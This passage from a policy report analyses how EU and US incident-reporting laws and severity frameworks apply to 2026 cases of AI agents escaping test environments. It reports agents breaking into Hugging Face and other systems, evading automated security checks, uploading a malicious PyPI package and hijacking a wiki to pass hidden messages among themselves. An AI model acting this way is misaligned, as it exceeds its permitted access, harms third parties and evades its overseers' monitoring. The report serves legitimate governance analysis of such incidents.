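| All breaches at large financial firms, Verizon | 117 | 50 |
| All breaches in the financial sector, Verizon | 927 | 1,300 |

The database entries are too few to show a trend. Verizon's breach figures fell by more than half for large firms but rose by 40% for the whole sector, and most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large firms probably reflects noise and changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Breaches made up 87% of the incidents recorded at large firms in the earlier period and 96% in the later one, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally and outsiders never hear of them.

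Exposure was even harder to estimate because it should include all attacks, even failed and undetected ones, and attackers do not disclose their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 firms were large enough to qualify, but the number of possible targets does not measure how often they were attacked.

No source separated breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI in support of an attack and assumed that effectively all sophisticated attacks on the sector used it. This assumption is defensible under such a broad definition, but it turns a question about AI-enabled attacks into one about sophisticated attacks in general. A narrower definition, such as intrusions in which an AI agent chose most of the steps, would keep the focus on AI but leave very few documented cases to count.

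They concluded that attacks and the use of AI in them had both probably increased, but nobody could tell from public evidence whether each attack had become more or less likely to cause a breach, so they declined to classify the trend. Government authorities might be able to classify it, because financial firms report incidents and breaches to them directly.

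## Which incidents the law requires companies to report

The law requires financial firms to report breaches to the authorities, but AI developers have had similar duties only recently. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. These laws mostly define a reportable event by the harm it causes, such as a death or a failure of critical infrastructure. The AI agents that broke into companies during tests in 2026 are not known to have caused either, so whether anyone had to report those break-ins depends on the exact wording of the laws.

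### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties that share one definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

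An incident counts as serious only if it has already led to one of the listed harms. Unauthorised access and data theft are not on the list. An agent that copies a company's files therefore causes a serious incident only if the copying amounts to serious harm to property or breaches a fundamental-rights obligation, for example because the files contain personal data.

Article 73 applies the definition to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Providers must report to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure, and a company may send an incomplete report first, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A hacking agent in a developer's test would rarely be a high-risk system. The European Commission's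 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system. It does not cover the second duty, which is the one that matters for the 2026 break-ins.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but it does not set a number of days. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable on the market, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

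### What the Code of Practice adds

The deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI has signed all of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which independent experts drafted, gives a signatory two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach", ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches explicitly include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether by an outsider or by the model itself.

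The five-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the period would have ended on 25 July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Those warnings would not have started the reporting period for the Hugging Face breach, because it had not yet happened.

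A signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but the harm must have already occurred. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The company must provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no separate deadline. Companies include data on them only if they seem connected to a serious incident.

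A company could argue that the code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms in the Act's definition of "serious incident." That definition does not mention cybersecurity, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act. The better reading is that the drafters listed cyberattacks because they meant companies to report them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Commission guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but those guidelines, like the code, aren't binding.

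### "Critical safety incident" in three US states

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

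The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materialises, meaning that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

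The remaining kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. The earlier version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a frontier model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would have been a strong candidate for reporting under that wording, since nobody had asked for it and a developer could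 not easily have called it harmless.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition. However, the clause on deception could apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web reported that the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. An agent that disguises its traffic deceives its developer, but one that uses a route nobody monitors may only have avoided detection. If the evasion was deceptive, the developer would also have to judge whether it showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The law leaves that judgement initially to the developer, although members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services.

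### Federal rules for victims

The main federal statute on cyber incident reporting is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires organisations in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts.

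CIRCIA would not fully close that gap even with a final rule in force, because it requires the victim to report. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would have had to report the July intrusion if it counted as a covered organisation, but OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did. Similarly, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule requires listed companies to disclose only material cybersecurity incidents that endanger their own systems or data, within four business days of deciding that an incident is material.

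A victim's report is useful, but it often can't show that AI was involved or identify whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. If OpenAI had never come forward, the official record might still describe an unidentified attacker. A developer's report can supply this information, which is why the AI laws require developers to report.

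### Whether the EU duty reaches a test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Anselm Küsters, Centre for European Policy, 2026) argues that this exclusion probably puts the Hugging Face intrusion outside the EU's reporting rules, because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural, since developers carry out their most demanding tests before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

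But the intrusion also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* emphasises that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had reporting duties. OpenAI describes an internal research model as the primary driver of the intrusion, but Sol's supporting role could be enough, because the code covers a model whose involvement led to a breach "directly or indirectly". The version OpenAI tested had reduced safeguards, but it still counts as the released model because the code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model.

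The Act may also cover a model that a company keeps in-house. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume otherwise. One of the Act's recitals exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights, which suggests that the Act covers some internal uses. The voluntary code also calls for signatories to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but it cannot extend the Act to anything the Act excludes.

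Under an exception in Article 2(8), the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents acted in the real world, but the Act defines this kind of testing as a way to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside one. The text can therefore be read to require a report of a break-in from a developer that deliberately tested on the open internet but not from one whose containment failed, which would be an odd result.

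Bastians and Herbosch (2026) address the dispute most directly in a Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. They argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article when they write that the definition of a serious incident arguably "wouldn't cover" the intrusion, because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe a fundamental right or seriously harm property. Their reading of the definition is reasonable, but it is not what Bastians and Herbosch conclude about this case.

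The argument for reporting is strongest if it relies on both Sol's release and the code's category for cyberattacks. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which seems serious enough to count as a "serious cybersecurity breach". The argument is weaker under the four harms alone, because the Act does not settle whether copied files or compromised servers count as serious harm to property. It would be weaker still if only an unreleased model had taken part. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models include one by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and one by an internal research model, so the exemption is more directly relevant to them than to the Hugging Face incident.

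### How US texts treat evaluations

SB 53's exemption for evaluations is narrow in two ways. It applies only to the clause on deception, so a developer would still have to report a death that resulted from a test. The evaluation must also be "designed to elicit" the behaviour. For example, a developer doesn't have to report that a model lied to its overseers during a test of whether it would lie to them. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation was designed to measure whether models could write exploits, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exemption would not cover deception during that evaluation.

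The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a much broader exemption, which covers all structured testing, whatever the test was designed to find. Read literally, it would exempt the entire Hugging Face intrusion. It could also be read to exclude agents that leave their test environment, on the grounds that they are no longer inside structured testing. The second reading fits the sponsors' use of the intrusion as an example of the danger, but a company deciding whether to report would have an obvious reason to prefer the literal one.

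CIRCIA instead excludes an incident that somebody causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. This exempts a hired penetration tester's work, but not an intrusion by an agent that strays from its test into another company's server, because that company never requested it. This wording handles intrusions that begin in a test better than the other two wordings do, because it doesn't depend on the test's purpose. A law on AI incidents could use the same exclusion but place the reporting duty on developers.

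The table shows how each rule would apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, assuming that OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and that the later state laws were already in force.

| Rule | Who reports, and how soon | Must harm have happened? | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, within 2 to 15 days | Yes | No, because the agents were not a high-risk system |
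| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, "without undue delay" | Yes | Disputed, both on the testing exemption and on the harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, within 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Yes, but the breach itself is enough | Probably yes through GPT-5.6 Sol, by 25 July |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yes, except for deception | Probably not, though the deception clause is arguable |
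| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, within 72 hours | As in California | As in California |
| CIRCIA, under a final rule | Victims in critical infrastructure sectors, within 72 hours | Yes, a substantial incident | Only Hugging Face would report on its own systems, and only if covered |
| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | AI developers | Depends on the event | No on a literal reading, because it began in a structured test |

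A company could therefore have to report the same intrusion within five days in the EU and not at all in California, mainly because the European code lists cyberattacks as harms in themselves. Whether the model has been released matters in Europe but not in California, where the duty covers developers once they begin training a frontier model. A law that covered unreleased models, as California's does, and listed cyberattacks as a category of harm, as the code does, would have removed most of the doubt about this case.

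### The AI Office's first cases

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but this does not prove that it had to, because companies can report voluntarily. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company unsure whether it must report may find it safer to do so. The duty to report already existed in July, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August.

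Those powers include requests for information. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

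By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Its questions, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It should not have needed to ask how many incidents had occurred, because a working reporting system would have told it about the serious ones. The companies may have counted fewer events as serious than the Commission would.

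Groups that want stronger enforcement have urged the EU to follow up by using its other powers, including its own evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them for supplying incomplete information. A request for information is an early step and does not establish that either company broke the law. The AI Office might conclude that the testing exemption applies, which could leave it little to enforce for the tests themselves.

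### The cases OpenAI did not clearly report

In September 2026, independent researchers disclosed that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

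On the known facts, it is doubtful that this was a failure to follow the EU's rules, although Euractiv presents it as one. The definition seems not to cover failed attempts, since they cause none of the four harms and are hard to call serious breaches. If OpenAI's account is right, there may not even have been an attempt.

In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing. But eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Neither article gives a date for any filing.

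Euractiv infers from the unreported cases that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. That inference is much weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki takeover, because nobody stole anything there, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, and the event barely fits the Act's definition, if it fits at all. The date of any report also matters, because one filed only after researchers had exposed the takeover would hardly have served as an early warning.

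Outsiders discovered both cases. A deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident has little effect if the provider never notices the incident. The code partly addresses this by asking signatories to search media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. The researchers who found the RubyGems traces therefore did some of the work that OpenAI is responsible for under this system.

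### How long companies took to tell anyone

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

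A month is about six times the code's limit for a cybersecurity breach and twice California's limit for a critical safety incident. Neither rule necessarily applied, so this is only a comparison of speed. The reason OpenAI gave, an unfinished investigation, would not be a good reason to miss a deadline under the EU rules, because they let companies send an incomplete first report and mark what they do not yet know.

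Google's delay over the Gemini break-ins was longer, at nearly two months, but the delay was in telling the public, not a government. None of the reporting duties on AI developers discussed here would have required Google to tell the public. Under Article 55, companies report to the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets and other information confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

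These duties also do not ensure that victims learn of an incident. The developer must report to the AI Office or a state agency, which may then decide to warn an affected company. In Australia the government was the victim, so the email both warned the victim and informed the authorities. If a small company has not noticed an intrusion, as happened in two of Anthropic's cases, a quick warning from the developer may help it more than a thorough report to a regulator.

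Some officials have used legal powers that do not depend on an AI reporting law. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent it a subpoena. Officials can use a subpoena to obtain records that no reporting form covers, but only after they know of an incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. The traces would have shown early whether anyone directed the intrusion. They could also contain security flaws and private data, so a company would have to remove a lot before publishing them.

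### Voluntary notice and the planned federal process

Disclosure in the United States still depends largely on the companies. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster and disclosed more cases. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Audits can find unreported incidents, but they do not give victims warning during an attack.

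The federal agencies' definition of a control incident would be a better trigger for notification than the state laws' definition, because it covers a break-in during a test even if no one is hurt. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and a company that uses the definition internally still decides whom to tell.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed its models' conduct on government websites, which prompted a White House reporting mandate, according to Curi and colleagues. The federal government has been designing a reporting process since then, and its designers face choices on which existing laws differ. If they require physical harm, the process will miss nearly all of the 2026 break-ins. If they exempt structured testing, it will miss the Hugging Face intrusion, and if they cover only released models, it will miss some of Anthropic's cases. Covering every control incident would include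 all of these, but it could also bring in many trivial events unless the process defined "significant".

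## Severity scales, near misses and escalation

A reporting process that covers every control incident needs a way to separate serious incidents from trivial ones. The US definition of a cybersecurity incident can't do this, because an event either meets it or doesn't. An agent that copies a company's whole customer database certainly causes an incident, but an agent whose attack on the company's website is blocked may cause one too, because the definition includes imminent danger. A simple count gives both the same weight. A severity scale ranks incidents, and an escalation rule sets who must be told about each one, based on its rank.

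*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no standard method for assessing the severity of AI incidents. Several scales exist, but they variously measure the harm an event did, the harm it could have done, how far the operator lost control, or how far the event spread.

### What the scales measure

The most common severity scales measure harm done. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. For privacy, it means a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. The top level is so high that every known AI intrusion, including the one at Hugging Face, ranks near the bottom.

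MIT's incident tracker rates the same ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), each kind gets separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred severity, which makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 for the 1,498 incidents in the data. This detail is useful, but ranking the incidents also requires deciding whether moderate harm of four kinds is worse than severe harm of one.

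Analysts can also weight incidents by severity level, so that serious ones count for more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for autonomous vehicles. Of the incidents it covers, 96% were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial", with a weight of 10. The number of incidents had levelled off while the weighted total drifted upwards, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.078). A weighted trend in AI intrusions would probably be just as hard to distinguish from chance, since most known cases did little damage.

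An incident's potential harm can be rated much higher than its actual harm. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in to a service. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rates the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. The potential harm rating is a better guide for prevention, but it depends on what the rater imagines a criminal would have done with the tokens.

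Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A deviation falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, as do all the 2026 break-ins on the known facts. The blocked attack and the stolen database would both be deviations. The scale achieves Stix and colleagues' aim of stopping people "crying wolf" over small events, but it can't rank those events against each other.

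*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also covers only events more severe than most of these cases, those from which recovery is extremely costly or impossible. Its distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control is more useful here because the two need different responses. Responders escalate their countermeasures when an AI is intentionally undermining human control, but rely on automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, when control has failed by accident.

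Spread is the easiest property to measure because investigators can count affected machines, companies or countries without having to agree on a value for the damage. But it can be a misleading measure of severity, since a harmless program can reach thousands of machines and a thief may need access to only one.

Defenders of ordinary networks already have tools for scoring incidents. The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, from NCCIC, a cyber response centre in the US Department of Homeland Security, calculates a score from choices about factors such as functional impact. Its values are notional, and NCCIC recommends that organisations adapt them to their own needs, which means two organisations can give the same intrusion different scores.

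### Eight gates and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues combine harm, potential harm, control and spread in a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The outcome is "escalate" if countries have to coordinate, "alert" if sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" if no international response is needed, although a national regulator might still act.

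| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate, even without confirmed harm |
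| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others within a set period? | If so, assess them together |
| 5a. Harm category | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | If so, rate it under 5b |
| 5b. Harm severity | Is the harm at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | If so, escalate when criterion 6 also applies |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containment require international coordination? | Escalate at level 4 or above; otherwise cross-border relevance can lead to an alert |
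| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate ground for escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a closely averted incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries? | If so, alert |

Assessors also discard any incident that triggers none of these criteria. Criterion 3 follows the World Health Organization's rule for diseases such as smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case. For criterion 7, assessors consider separately whether responders can contain the event, regain control, repair the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state.

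Gomez and colleagues left out the attacker's intent because responders can rarely determine it in the first hours. They also left out the system's level of autonomy. But criterion 3 still partly depends on both, because an assessor can't tell whether a developer has lost control of an agent without knowing whether somebody directed it.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues worked through the flowchart with ten incidents, in the style of a security tabletop exercise. For each, they considered at which gate it would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. Five incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

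Only two of the ten were clearly about computer security. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code in 2025 triggered immediate escalation. The Moltbook exposure, which Gomez and colleagues class as a multi-agent case, led to an alert through the near-miss gate. It is debatable whether Moltbook should have passed the first gate, because the researchers found an exposed database and the published description doesn't mention an AI system causing the exposure.

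The framework's designers ran this test themselves, with no independent set of correct answers to compare with theirs. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. The walkthrough therefore helps identify where the gates are hard to apply, but it can't show how often they give the right result.

Gomez and colleagues say the severity scale has no way to add up harm across categories, which creates a difficulty for the severity gate. Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok scored level 3 in several harm categories but never reached level 4 in any, and the same was true of psychological harm from chatbots. Both cases still came out as escalate after Gomez and colleagues assessed many small harms together. Those two results seem to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

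Gomez and colleagues say four design patterns cause existing rules to miss incidents. Many rules require confirmed harm, but a developer may see that someone has copied its model's weights and never learn what the thief did with them. They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

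Rules also tend to treat each incident separately. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 of the deepfakes an hour. Each was perhaps at level 2 or 3, but together they reached level 4 or 5. The equivalent in computer security would be an agent that makes the same minor intrusion on hundreds of websites.

Another problem is that developers can't check in practice whether some thresholds have been met. For example, they can't tell directly from a log whether a model has infringed an EU obligation on fundamental rights. California's thresholds are much clearer, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them.

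The last pattern is relying on separate events when the harm is continuous, as when chatbots worsen some users' mental health. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues want regulators to monitor the rate of harm and act when it exceeds an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. This could also work for break-ins during tests, since a regulator could demand an explanation from any tester whose rate rose. But a low average doesn't help a company that an agent breaks into, so the tolerance would have to supplement individual reports.

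### Running the package upload through the gates

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, where it stayed for less than an hour and reached 15 outside systems. The case is a useful test of Gomez and colleagues' published criteria because the result depends almost entirely on one phrase. They did not assess the case, so what follows applies their criteria to it.

The upload easily meets criterion 1, since Anthropic's transcripts show the model doing it. It normally meets criterion 2 as well. But under the framework, existing legal exclusions take precedence, so a law that exempted all structured testing would end the assessment here, before anyone considered the harm.

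Criterion 3 depends on whether Anthropic lost control of the model, since there was no weapon and nobody took the model's weights. This could count as loss of control because Mythos 5 acted on the public internet, outside the limits Anthropic had meant to impose, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records in July. It might not count, because Anthropic could have ended the run at any time and the activity stopped when the session timed out. If it does count, the result is "escalate", and governments would have to coordinate over the package even though it was online for less than an hour.

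If the answer is no, the assessment continues. The upload shares a root cause, an accidental internet connection, with Anthropic's other three incidents, so they may be grouped under criterion 4, depending on the time window. Even together, their known harm is well below level 4. PyPI has users all over the world, but it could contain the package by deleting it, without government help. There is no known permanent damage. The upload does meet criterion 8, because the same kind of misconfiguration affected other developers' tests, and the result of the assessment is "alert".

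The test results don't show which answer is right. The espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although it doesn't clearly meet any of the three listed conditions. If it counted as loss of developer control because the attackers got around Claude's safeguards, the package upload should count too. But the case of a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer for rejecting its work triggered only an alert, even though Gomez and colleagues classified it as loss of control. That may be because nobody had identified the agent's operator or model.

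The narrower reading seems better because, under the broad one, almost every control incident would escalate immediately, and the gates for severity and spread would rarely affect the decision.

The example also shows that "near miss" has two meanings. The US agencies use the term only for events that stopped short of an incident, so it can't apply to the upload, which was a control incident. Under criterion 8, the upload is a near miss of something worse, such as the package spreading to ordinary users' computers.

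### DORA's thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, sets disruption thresholds that a firm can mostly check against its own records. Gomez and colleagues list more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and a financial impact above €100,000. California's $1 billion threshold for property damage is roughly ten thousand times DORA's threshold for financial impact.

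DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause. Suppose a faulty update causes four outages, each affecting 30,000 of a large bank's clients. No single outage reaches the 100,000-client threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients if different people are affected each time. If the bank assessed each outage alone, it could treat all four as minor.

These thresholds would have missed some of what happened in 2026. The package upload was far too short and reached far too few systems to meet the duration or client thresholds. An intruder who quietly copies a database may not interrupt any service. DORA's approach would also be hard for AI developers to use. A bank knows how many of its own clients an outage affected, but a developer whose agent has broken into another company usually doesn't know how many clients that company has.

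### Whether companies should report near misses

The argument for reporting near misses is that investigators can learn from them before anyone dies, and it comes largely from aviation. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA record accidents and the precursors and near misses that expose weaknesses. Experts have used those records to develop safety procedures. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

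In the Hugging Face case, the open internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May was at least a near miss. If the company had reported it to other developers, they could have checked their own test networks before July.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy-to-use reporting channels that protect the people who use them, and a routine for turning reports into better tests and guidance. It also suggests introducing faults into realistic workflows to see whether an organisation notices and recovers. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation does.

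Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required near-miss reports as of April 2026. By November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) was using explicit coverage of near misses as an indicator for judging official reporting arrangements.

The most practical objection to near-miss reporting is volume. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their tests because there is so much data. A regulator that received a form for every open connection could easily overlook the few that mattered. But this is mainly an argument for ranking near misses by potential harm, so that companies report the worst promptly and the rest as totals.

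Companies also fear blame. A near-miss report is a written admission that a control failed, and a plaintiff could use it after a later accident. The more a report harms the company that files it, the less reason its staff have to look for problems. Aviation's no-blame principle addresses this. The principle is easier to defend for near misses than for break-ins, because a near miss has no victim who might want compensation, though it would be harder to defend for a company that kept leaving the same connection open.

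A report can also reveal weaknesses to attackers, particularly if it describes how to escape a test environment that other developers still use. Confidential channels and delayed publication reduce this risk. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* suggests standard procedures for anonymising incident data before sharing it, although this may not conceal which company was involved when only a few could have run the test.

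Letting developers decide whether to report near misses remains a basic problem despite these objections. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them, while those who could assess the harm often can't see what caused it. This is a good reason to require reporting of at least the most serious near misses.

### Severity scores in the US guidance

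The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA says some of its practices may apply differently depending on an incident's severity. It mentions two factors, the agent's uninstructed actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but doesn't define severity levels. It lists "Incident Severity Scores" as future work.

In the meantime, the agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scoring for control incidents and near misses. Two developers following this guidance could score the package upload differently, one giving it a low score because it lasted less than an hour and probably reached only isolated systems, and the other a high score because a model had published malware where anyone could download it.

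As of early December 2026, no US agency appears to have adopted a common scale. When NIST published its workshop report on 2 November, its announcement listed areas for future work such as evidence collection and information sharing, but did not mention severity scores.

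## What imprecise terms cost in policy and public communication

Without a common severity scale, most people judge an AI incident by the words that companies, journalists and officials use for it. Three errors are especially common: calling a test an attack, describing AI assistance as autonomy, and calling an intrusion just a test.

### Who pays for each error

Calling a test an attack mostly harms defenders. When ESET announced PromptLock, a university prototype, as the first AI-powered ransomware, security teams had reason to look for criminals who did not exist. Imprecise terms can also lead lawmakers to choose the wrong remedy. Tougher penalties for criminals who misuse AI would not have prevented the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, because it began in a company's own test environment.

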